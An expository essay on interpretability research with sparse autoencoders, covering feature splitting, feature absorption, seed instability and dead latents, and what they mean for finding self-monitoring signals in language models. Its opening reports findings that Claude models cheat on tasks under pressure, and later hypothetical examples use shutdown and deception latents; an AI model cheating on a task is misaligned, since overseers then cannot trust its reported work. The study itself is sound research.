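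In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Labenz describes later findings that Claude's apparent emotions often shift quickly from desperation to guilt and relief when it decides to cheat on a task under pressure. Activations that change at the decision are more interesting than a feature that is active throughout, though a story about a cheating student might produce the same sequence.

Labenz was also a bit alarmed that, in the few examples Anthropic had shared, Claude Mythos Preview's emotion readings were negative on the first token of a session, the word "Human". A language model of this kind computes each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. The first token has nothing before it, so the same word in that position gives the same activations every time. The reading therefore can't be a reaction to anything in the conversation, but it could reflect associations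 the model has learned for the word or some peculiarity of the first position.

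## Feature splitting: one property divided among many latents

The number of latents a property gets depends on the dictionary as well as on the model. In a larger dictionary, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Yet researchers who pick out a latent labeled "deception", or count the latents whose labels mention AI, usually treat each latent as one property of the model.

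### Why larger dictionaries split latents

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described splitting in a tiny one-layer language model. The researchers trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on the same activations. The smallest had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The middle one had three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third responded to strings that decode into ordinary text, though the researchers didn't recognize this pattern at first. The largest had many more.

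The model was the same each time, so the extra latents came from training the SAE. Suppose the model's activation on base64 text is a direction $b$ plus a small extra part, $u$ on letters and $v$ on digits. An SAE with one latent for base64 will learn a direction somewhere between $b+u$ and $b+v$, so its reconstruction will be slightly wrong on every base64 token. With two latents, it can learn $b+u$ and $b+v$ separately. Only one of them is active on any token, so the sparsity penalty barely changes, but the reconstruction error falls. Each further latent can reduce the error again by fitting a smaller difference.

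The narrower latents can reflect distinctions that affect the model's predictions. A base64 token made of digits is rarely followed by another, because the tokenizer would normally have merged the two, and the model's predictions reflect this. A broad latent for "the" in mathematical prose makes words such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely, while a narrower one for "the" in machine learning text does the same for "dataset" and "classifier". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the" in different contexts.

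Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries summarize this set. But they noticed that latents merged as well as split when the dictionary grew. Merging is a problem for the conjecture because the merged latent may not be closer to the model's own units than the two it replaced.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

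In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger dictionaries approach a canonical set of units. They define a canonical set as unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they moved latents between dictionaries of different sizes, a method they call stitching. They first compared the decoder direction of each latent in a larger GPT-2 dictionary with every direction in a smaller one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If the best match was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in a dictionary half the size had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its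 error, so these latents carried information that the smaller SAE lacked.

The remaining latents mostly carried information that the smaller SAE already had. Adding one to the smaller SAE tended to increase the error, because the reconstruction then contained the same information twice. Leask and colleagues therefore had to swap these latents in for their counterparts in the smaller SAE.

Some of these latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary at once. Leask and colleagues explain this with colored shapes. If a network represents three colors and three shapes, a dictionary can cover them with six latents, and a blue square activates two. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, and a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of strength 1, the two separate latents have a total L1 penalty of 2, while a single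 latent that points along their sum gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. Training with an L1 penalty can therefore give an SAE a "blue square" latent even if the model always handles color and shape separately.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of its 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

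The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these breakdowns are incomplete, and the parts may not be atomic. But the parts closely resembled the latents of an ordinary small dictionary, which suggests that many latents in large dictionaries are combinations of latents a small dictionary already has. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. They studied only two small models, with dictionaries far smaller than the ones for Claude.

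### What changes with the random seed

The latents an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on a layer of the small open model Pythia 160M. Both had about 32,000 latents and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They differed only in the seed, which sets the starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent in one SAE with a different latent in the other to maximize the total similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7.

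SAEs trained with different seeds shared 42% of their latents. When nine seeds were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared between seeds.

Latents without a counterpart had lower-scoring labels on average, though some scored high. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label had a detection score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity to it of just 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. So a clear, specific label doesn't show that another run would find the same latent.

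Leask and colleagues had reported a much higher overlap, 94%, between dictionaries of the same size. They used L1 SAEs, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more consistent than TopK ones, and they accepted any sufficiently similar decoder direction as a match. Many of their dictionaries were also smaller, and overlap falls as dictionaries grow. Paulo and Belrose warn that agreement between two Gemma Scope SAEs is weaker evidence than it appears, because the collection's developers told them that every SAE in it started from the same seed.

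Overlap increases with longer training, but the usual measures of quality don't show when training has been long enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. At 25 million tokens, reconstruction was generally very close to the reference. But in a TopK variant, the share of latents that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For L1 SAEs, it rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

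Pairs that did not meet the criterion could differ completely. In one moderately similar pair, the label for the latent from the short run was about cancer and other medical topics, while its partner's label was about mathematical expressions and code.

This experiment varied the amount of data, not the seed. Two of the three latent pairs that Ghosh and colleagues show have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Runs with independent seeds might agree even less. High explained variance is therefore not a reason to expect a self-related latent from one SAE to appear in another.

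### How an SAE cuts up a continuous quantity

The properties in the examples so far divide fairly naturally into parts, but an SAE can also split continuous properties, such as temperature or the time of year. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) demonstrated this by training L1 SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents to reconstruct points on a circle. Each latent became active on one arc, and the arcs were narrower in SAEs with more latents.

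The reason is much the same as for the blue square. If four latents point up, down, left and right, a point halfway between up and right needs two of them, each with an activity of about 0.71, for a total of 1.41. With eight latents, one can point straight at it with an activity of 1. The total loss continued to fall slightly until the circle had dozens of latents. But a circle has no natural dividing points, so the borders between the arcs depend on the size of the dictionary and on chance during training.

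Researchers call a curved, low-dimensional set of activations like this one a feature manifold. Michaud and colleagues also worked out how manifolds could affect the rest of the dictionary. They treat training as a decision about how many latents $n_i$ to give each feature $i$, so as to minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss that remains on it when it has $n_i$ latents, and $N$ is the size of the dictionary. A feature that is simply present or absent needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. A manifold may gain a little from every extra latent. If the manifold is common enough, giving it a thousandth latent can reduce the total loss more than giving a rare feature its first. In one simulation with a single manifold of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents covered only 3 million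 features.

If real dictionaries behaved like this, a rare signal about the network's own state could easily get no latent. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real dictionaries do. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, the SAEs stopped dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs.

There is better evidence that real SAEs fragment continuous quantities to some extent. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and examined how they represented ages, colors, temperatures, days and years. For years, most SAEs had some latents that activated once every ten years, matching the last digit, and others that represented the decade. Reconstructing a manifold took many more latents than it had dimensions, and the latents partly duplicated one another.

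Bhalla and colleagues also looked for groups of latents without specifying a subject in advance. They searched for latents that tend to be active together or to exclude each other, after adjusting for how often each one is active. One group formed a scale of uncertainty in scientific text, tracking the degree of measurement error and imprecision. This uncertainty is in what the text describes and may be unrelated to the model's own confidence, but it shows that graded uncertainty can be spread over several latents.

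### Confidence as a graded signal

A model's confidence in an answer presumably also varies by degree. Suppose a model had one internal signal that ran from sure to unsure and used it to decide when to hedge. An SAE could split that signal into one latent for slight doubt and another for strong doubt. It could also combine doubt with common topics, as in the blue square example, and produce separate latents for doubt about dates, doubt about athletes and doubt about lines of code. Their labels would probably name only the topics, as with "obscure names" for failed recall, so a reader would be unlikely to guess that the latents belonged together.

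Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found a signal that might fit this description. They gave 11 models correct and incorrect answers to the same questions and tried to distinguish the two using the models' activations. A simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.97, depending on the model. The useful information occupied only 2 to 8 dimensions, and adding more made detection worse. Within those dimensions, comparing an activation with the average for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones was enough to classify it. Yet latents from existing SAEs each explained less than 6% of the variance.

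So a signal can be simple in the activations even if no single latent captures it well. Splitting would explain this, but so would a dictionary that mostly left the signal out. It's also unclear how general the signal is. Probes trained on one set of questions did little better than chance on others until Cho and colleagues trained them on several sets together. The models were also reading answers that someone else had written, so the signal may reflect whether a statement is true rather than whether the model's own recall has succeeded.

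Not every signal of this type is split among many latents. Vicentino's best single latent for known entities did almost as well as a probe. Researchers have to check each case, and failing to find one good latent for confidence is weak evidence that the model lacks a confidence signal.

### Counting and removing fragments

Splitting makes the number of self-related latents a poor measure of how richly a model represents itself. A one-layer model can have over a hundred latents for "the" because the word is so common that fitting its contexts closely greatly reduces the SAE's training loss, not because the model understands the word especially deeply. We should expect a large SAE trained on chat logs in which people often ask about AI feelings to have many latents for such conversations, and a larger SAE for the same model would probably have more.

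Splitting can also produce a latent labeled "AI asked about its feelings" even if the model has no separate representation of being asked about its own feelings. The latent could be a combination of ordinary parts for questions, emotions and chatbots, just as the Einstein latent combines scientists, fame and Germany. Or it could be one piece of a broad latent for personal questions, most of which people ask each other. Researchers could check this by breaking the latent's direction into parts with a meta-SAE, and by looking for the latent it came from in a smaller dictionary.

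The opposite error can arise when researchers remove a latent to see whether it matters. Suppose a model declines to answer when its doubt signal is high, and an SAE has divided that signal among 20 latents, each active on a different 5% of the doubtful questions. Removing one latent can affect at most 5 refusals in 100, which is easy to mistake for noise. If the latents overlap, the effect will probably be even smaller. The researchers might conclude that doubt plays no role in refusals, even though the mechanism still works on almost every doubtful question.

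A partial effect is ambiguous for the same reason. The latents that McKenzie and colleagues linked to Llama's restarts may have played only a limited role, or they may have been only some of the latents involved.

One remedy is to remove the whole group at once, but its members can be hard to find. Latents that cover different parts of a scale may not have similar decoder directions, and Bhalla and colleagues could not recover known groups by comparing those directions. Comparing which latents were active together worked better, but they consider this a workaround because latents that respond to several things at once obscure the pattern. Another option is to use labeled examples to find the relevant subspace, then remove it. When Cho and colleagues did this, detection of correct answers fell to chance.

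### Whether broad features are more stable

Someone who relies on SAEs could reply that only the finest latents vary from run to run. Broad features might recur in every run, and a claim about self-monitoring could rely on those alone.

The best test of this reply is in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents and a different seed, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they measured how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar decoder direction. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs did, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also repeated the measurement for other types of SAE.

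| Type of SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures mostly support the reply. Stable latents were active more than twice as often as unstable ones, and their labels more often described phrases and meanings. Unstable latents tended to respond to spelling, such as words that begin with "Tor". Removing stable latents also worsened the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. A broad latent that is active in most chatbot conversations therefore has a good chance of recurring.

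How often a latent is active doesn't perfectly predict whether other SAEs will share it, though. Paulo and Belrose found that a fair number of their unmatched latents were active more often than the latents all nine SAEs shared. More training doesn't eliminate the instability either, since about 8% of the TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

More seriously, a latent can recur in every run and still be an artifact. The penalty that favors "blue square" over "blue" and "square" is the same for every seed, so a combination that is common enough in the text could appear every time. Recurrence rules out an accident of the starting weights, but it doesn't show that the latent is one of the model's own units or that it would survive in a larger dictionary.

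The reply is also weakest for signals like confidence. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents rarely recurred individually, but the subspace they occupied as a group did. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features had independent directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The independent features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model. But different runs could easily divide a graded signal that occupies a few dimensions in different ways, so researchers who want to know whether such a signal is reproducible should compare the subspaces rather than the individual latents.

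## Feature absorption: silent gaps in a feature that looks general

Feature absorption is harder to notice than a complete split, where a researcher who looks for the broad latent will find it missing. In absorption, the broad latent stays in the dictionary, has a sensible label and responds correctly to most examples, but it is inactive in a few contexts where it should be active. A narrower latent carries its information there instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and traced it to the pressure for sparsity.

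### Why training favors absorption

Absorption arises when one property implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with S. Suppose a model represents "the speaker is an AI" by a direction $p$ and "someone has asked the speaker about being shut down" by a direction $c$. Both directions have length 1, they are perpendicular, and $c$ never occurs without $p$. Nobody has shown that a real model has these two directions.

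The activation is $p$ on most tokens that an AI speaks and $p + c$ on tokens about its shutdown. If a dictionary has one latent for $p$ and another for $c$, it needs both on the shutdown tokens, each with an activity of 1, so the L1 penalty there is 2. The SAE could instead point the second latent's decoder along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$. That latent can then reconstruct the whole vector by itself with an activity of $\sqrt{2}$, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41.

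For this to work, the first latent has to be inactive on the shutdown tokens, or the reconstruction would contain $p$ twice. An encoder that reads along $p - c$ does exactly this:

$$(p-c)\cdot p = 1 \qquad\qquad (p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The first latent's decoder still points along $p$, and its label would probably still be "the speaker is an AI", but it no longer responds when someone has asked the AI about shutdown. Both dictionaries reconstruct every token perfectly, so reconstruction error doesn't prevent this change. The change leaves fewer latents active, as a "blue square" latent does, but here the general latent survives with a gap in it.

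Training can also reach this arrangement gradually. Let $\delta$ run from 0, for two separate latents, to 1, for full absorption. By a formula from Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C²R*, the penalty on a shutdown token is

$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

which falls all the way from 2 to 1.41. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result with a slightly different setup, in which the benefit of absorption is proportional to how often the two properties occur together. A TopK SAE benefits too, because using one latent instead of two leaves room for another.

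Real features are less tidy than this, so Chanin and colleagues also trained small SAEs on artificial data. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent was often weakly active instead of completely inactive, which they call partial absorption. This also happened when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. The general latent's activation was then 0.67 when both features were present, compared with 1.00 when only the general feature was present.

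### The first-letter study

To measure absorption in a real model, researchers need a property whose correct value they know for every token. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word. They showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They recorded the activations at that word and trained a linear probe to detect each letter, keeping 20% of the words for testing. They also ran the same activations through the Gemma Scope SAEs for the residual stream, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

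For most letters, one or two latents clearly matched the probe's direction, but no SAE did as well as the probe. In very sparse SAEs, the best latents were usually right when they were active but missed many words. In less sparse SAEs, they missed fewer words but were active on more of the wrong ones.

One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words that start with S. Its F1 score was 0.81 (F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and 1 is perfect). But it was inactive on "short", a word the model can spell, and a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The second latent's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream.

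Chanin and colleagues then removed individual latents and measured how much this reduced the gap between the model's score for the right letter and its average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" latent reduced the gap by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. When they took the S direction out of the "short" latent and repeated the test, its effect disappeared. In this dictionary, the "short" latent evidently carried the information that the word starts with S.

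#### How the absorption rate works

A latent can also miss words because of ordinary feature splitting. In one dictionary, lowercase and capital L had separate latents. Chanin and colleagues distinguished splitting from absorption with k-sparse probing, which tests how well a probe can do with only $k$ latents. They trained a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights toward zero, then kept the $k$ latents with the largest weights and trained a new probe on those alone. If adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03, they counted that latent as part of a split. A second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 for L but made almost no difference for N.

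They then counted a word as absorbed if it met three conditions:

- The probe on the original activations identifies the letter correctly, but every latent in the split group is inactive.
- Removing one other latent affects the model's answer much more than removing any other does, by a margin of at least 1.0.
- That latent's direction has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the share of such words among those the probe gets right:

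$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed words}}{\text{words the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained themselves for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Wider and sparser SAEs had higher absorption rates. The rate varied greatly between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. Changing the width or sparsity could reduce absorption but didn't eliminate it.

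These rates are probably underestimates, because they leave out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the general direction. The method also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention heads have moved the information about the letter to the end of the prompt, so changing the activations at the word has little effect.

### Later measurements

SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, includes a version of the measure that works in every layer. As *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains, this version replaces the removal experiment with a calculation of how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. The calculation is faster but gives no direct evidence that the model uses the contribution.

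In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) applied a measure of this kind to ten categories unrelated to spelling: weekdays, months, seasons, numbers, colors, directions, countries, US cities, languages and animals. They trained SAEs with about 25,000 latents on GPT-2. For Batch TopK SAEs, a variant of TopK that lets the number of active latents differ between tokens, the average absorption score was 25% for first letters and 55% for the categories. The share of cases in which the main latents were completely inactive differed less, at 21% for first letters and 30% for the categories. The two tests used different kinds of text, so the comparison is rough, but absorption clearly occurs outside spelling too.

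The effect of sparsity is less settled. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) agrees with Chanin and colleagues that absorption of first-letter features increases as SAEs get wider and sparser. But in Dalili and Mahdavi's Batch TopK SAEs, the average absorption score rose as sparsity decreased, from 9% at an L0 of 60 to 32% at 240. They used a different model, and their average includes partial absorption, which may be more common when more latents are active. Still, it would be risky to assume that a less sparse dictionary is safer.

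Absorption also does not cause every gap in a latent. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* reports that some very sparse SAEs had no general latent for a given letter. The best latents for the letter were active on only 9% to 70% of its words, and no other latent had absorbed the rest.

Researchers have therefore measured absorption mainly on first letters, and less often on categories such as weekdays and countries. None of these studies measured it on a concept related to the model itself. The mechanism is general enough that we should expect it to affect some self-related latents, but we can't infer how many from the spelling results.

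### How absorption could hide self-monitoring

Suppose a model had a general signal for some internal state, such as a conflict between two possible answers, and an SAE had a latent for it. Absorption would be most likely in contexts common enough in the SAE's training text to have latents of their own. If that text included many chat logs, questions about the model's feelings, consciousness or shutdown could be such contexts. The general latent could then be inactive in the conversations where a researcher would look for it.

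The narrow latent that took over would probably get a topic label, such as "questions about AI shutdown". Removing the general latent to test whether it mattered would also be misleading. It would already be inactive in those conversations, so removing it would change nothing, even if the model relied heavily on the signal.

Complete silence may be uncommon for signals like this, because a topic rarely guarantees an internal state the way a word guarantees its first letter. A model can presumably answer some questions about shutdown without any conflict, for example. Partial absorption, where the general latent still activates but more weakly than it should, seems more likely. That could still mislead someone who counts a latent as active only above a threshold, or who compares its strength between topics.

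A gap could also have affected Ferrando and colleagues' search for latents that distinguish known from unknown entities, which ranked each latent by its lowest score across four entity types. If a latent for obscure films had absorbed the general signal for unknown names, the general latent would have scored near zero on films and ranked low, even if it scored well on the other three types. The latents they found evidently had no gap that large, but the ranking may have excluded others that did. The obvious way to guard against such gaps is to test recall, the share of true cases on which a latent activates.

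### How absorption could create a false module

The narrow latent can also mislead, because its decoder direction contains the general property. Steering the shutdown latent from the example with a strength of 10 adds about 7 units each of $c$ and $p$. If a researcher did this while the model was giving cooking advice, the model might start to describe itself as an AI and discuss its own nature. A simpler explanation would be that the steering had also pushed the model along the ordinary direction for an AI speaker, but the researcher could easily conclude that the latent belonged to a dedicated self-preservation module that shaped the model's whole view of itself.

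The general component can have this effect even when it is small. The "short" latent's similarity to the S direction was only 0.12, but it activated so strongly that it contributed about as much of that direction as the main latent normally did. Steering with a latent at its typical strength could therefore add a lot of a general property, even if the latent's direction has little similarity to that property's direction.

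Something like this might help explain why Berg and colleagues got similar results from six latents whose labels ranged from tactical deception to playing a character. If each latent's direction contained part of a broader direction for the assistant's character, steering any of them would affect that character. This is speculative, but researchers could test it much as Chanin and colleagues tested the "short" latent. They would estimate the broader direction separately, remove it from each latent's direction, and see whether steering still changed the claims of consciousness.

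### Dictionaries designed to reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested dictionaries at once. The smallest uses only the first $m_1$ latents, the next uses the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full set. Each one has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and the loss adds up their errors:

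$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1, m_2, \ldots\}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m} \rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full version also has a small extra term.) In the shutdown example, suppose the general latent is in the smallest dictionary and the shutdown latent is only in a larger one. On a token with both properties, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it isn't. Training therefore now has a reason to keep it active.

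Bussmann and colleagues found a clear example of the problem in a tiny model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the matching latent was inactive on "Lily" because a separate latent for that name activated instead. On artificial data with a known hierarchy, an ordinary SAE developed similar gaps, while a Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed active.

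This protection depends on the general latent coming earlier in the order than the narrow one. Early positions tend to go to features that help reconstruct a large share of the text. A general signal about the network's own condition might be rare even if it applies to many subjects, and it could then end up in the same late group as the latents that absorb it.

Another approach, used by the 2025 design OrtSAE, is to penalize similar decoder directions. This discourages absorption because the absorbing latent in the example has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the general one, compared with zero for the separate latents. Jin and colleagues object that this addresses absorption only indirectly, since the gap is in when the general latent is active. Their method, C²R, pairs each latent with its most similar neighbor and adds a penalty based on their activity across a batch of tokens. For each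 latent, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared activities.

Suppose an AI speaks 100 tokens, 10 of them about shutdown. The L1 penalty is 110 with separate latents and about 104 with full absorption (90 for the general latent and about 14 for the shutdown latent), so L1 favors absorption. The batch measure is $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{10} \approx 13.2$ for separate latents and $\sqrt{90} + \sqrt{20} \approx 14.0$ for absorption, so it favors separate latents. The full method also multiplies this measure by the squared similarity of the two directions, so the result is zero when they are perpendicular.

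Jin and colleagues compared these designs on Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 65,536 latents and an average of 100 active per token. The table gives averages over five training runs. A prediction score of 1 means that replacing the activations with their reconstructions leaves the model's output unchanged, and deleting the activations scores 0.

| Type of SAE | Absorption score | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
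| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.9621 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.9615 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.9628 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.9597 |

These are large reductions in absorption for very small changes in the predictions. The Matryoshka SAE had the least absorption and the largest loss. C²R had no such loss, though Jin and colleagues warn that it may suppress distinct features whose directions are fairly similar. Any penalty on similar directions might also suppress self-related features, if a model represented its own uncertainty and a speaker's uncertainty along similar directions.

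The gains don't appear everywhere. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests on GPT-2, Matryoshka SAEs of the main size had higher average first-letter absorption than TopK SAEs at all three sparsity levels (38% against 22% at an L0 of 120). On the ten categories, they did better than TopK at the two sparser settings and slightly worse at the third. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nested training doesn't guarantee the same useful features will recur in different runs.

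A tree-structured dictionary prevents the gap more directly. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), each latent below the top level has a parent and can be active only when its parent is. If the general AI latent were the shutdown latent's parent, the shutdown latent couldn't replace it, because it would be inactive whenever the general latent was. On GPT-2, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption as a Matryoshka SAE, and both had less than a TopK SAE, in contrast to Dalili and Mahdavi's result. The Tree SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than either of the other two. Its main drawback was that it had more latents that were never active.

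A tree can place a latent under an unrelated parent. Cao and colleagues found a latent for times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", that was weakly active whenever another latent responded to words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", though the two were unrelated. Tree SAEs had far fewer of these mismatches than other types of SAE, but still had some. A self-related latent could similarly appear under a general parent without being a special case of it.

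Dalili and Mahdavi replace single latents with groups of six directions that switch on together, so that one unit can cover a whole category and also represent its members. Average absorption on the ten categories was 24%, compared with 46% for the best of the other SAEs. The groups made the model's predictions slightly worse, and their labels scored 83%, against 86% to 88% for ordinary latents. That might be an acceptable tradeoff for a graded signal such as confidence, since a group could represent different levels without giving each its own latent.

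Existing claims still rely on dictionaries built without these better designs. The largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet has more than 500 times as many latents as the widest one that Chanin and colleagues tested. If absorption keeps increasing with width, many of the general latents in the Sonnet SAE probably have gaps.

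## Latents that never fire and latents that almost always fire

Absorption silences a latent in only a few contexts, but many latents in a large dictionary, called dead latents, never activate at all. A few others, called dense latents, are active on a large share of all tokens. Dead latents waste space in the dictionary, which makes a rare self-monitoring signal easier to miss. Dense latents are harder to interpret, because one that is active throughout a conversation could be a signal the model constantly uses or could merely look like one.

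### Why latents die

Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on any token in a sample of 10 million. The share of dead latents rose steeply with dictionary size.

| Latents in the dictionary | Share dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many live latents.

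Latents stay dead because of the way training adjusts weights. It changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in that weight would change the loss. Let $w_i$ be the encoder row of latent $i$ and $d_i$ its decoder direction. With an L1 penalty, the gradients on a token are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial d_i} = -2\,f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x})$$

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_i} = \begin{cases} \big(\lambda - 2\,d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})\big)\,x & \text{if } f_i(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

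In a ReLU SAE, a latent gets no gradient on tokens where it is inactive, so ordinary training cannot revive a latent that is inactive on every token. In a TopK SAE, a latent outside the K largest gets no gradient either, but it can become active again if the activations of other latents fall enough.

One remedy is resampling. Several times during training, researchers give the dead latents new weights, often ones that point toward inputs the SAE reconstructs badly. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this four times for some of the SAEs they used as comparisons. For their main SAEs they added an auxiliary loss instead. It takes the reconstruction error $e = x - \hat{x}$, picks the dead latents that come closest to being active (typically 512 of them), and trains these to reconstruct the error:

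$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\lVert e - \hat{e} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{e}$ is the dead latents' reconstruction of the error, and $\alpha$ is small, typically 1/32. Gao and colleagues also initialized each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. In their tests on GPT-2, up to 90% of latents died without these measures. Their 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4, which used these measures, had only 7% dead latents.

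The auxiliary loss could make it harder for latents to represent very rare signals, because it treats a latent as dead if it hasn't fired for about 10 million tokens. A latent for something that happens once in 50 million tokens would count as dead for most of training, and the auxiliary loss would keep training it to reduce the SAE's other reconstruction errors. Gao and colleagues note that this roughly limits how rare a latent can be, though the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let some latents fire less often than that.

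### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, they took 100 to 200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. They counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data and checked whether each dictionary had a latent for it.

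In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

A reconstruction can include a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state would together specify New York City. But someone who searched the latents' labels for New York City would not find it.

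*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) describes a related pattern in GPT-2's first layer. Among latents that respond to a single token, 66.5% were for tokens ranked between 1,000th and 10,000th in frequency, compared with 26.7% among latents that respond to several things. Rarer tokens and the thousand most common ones were underrepresented, so both are apparently less likely to get a latent of their own.

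#### How rare is noticing an error?

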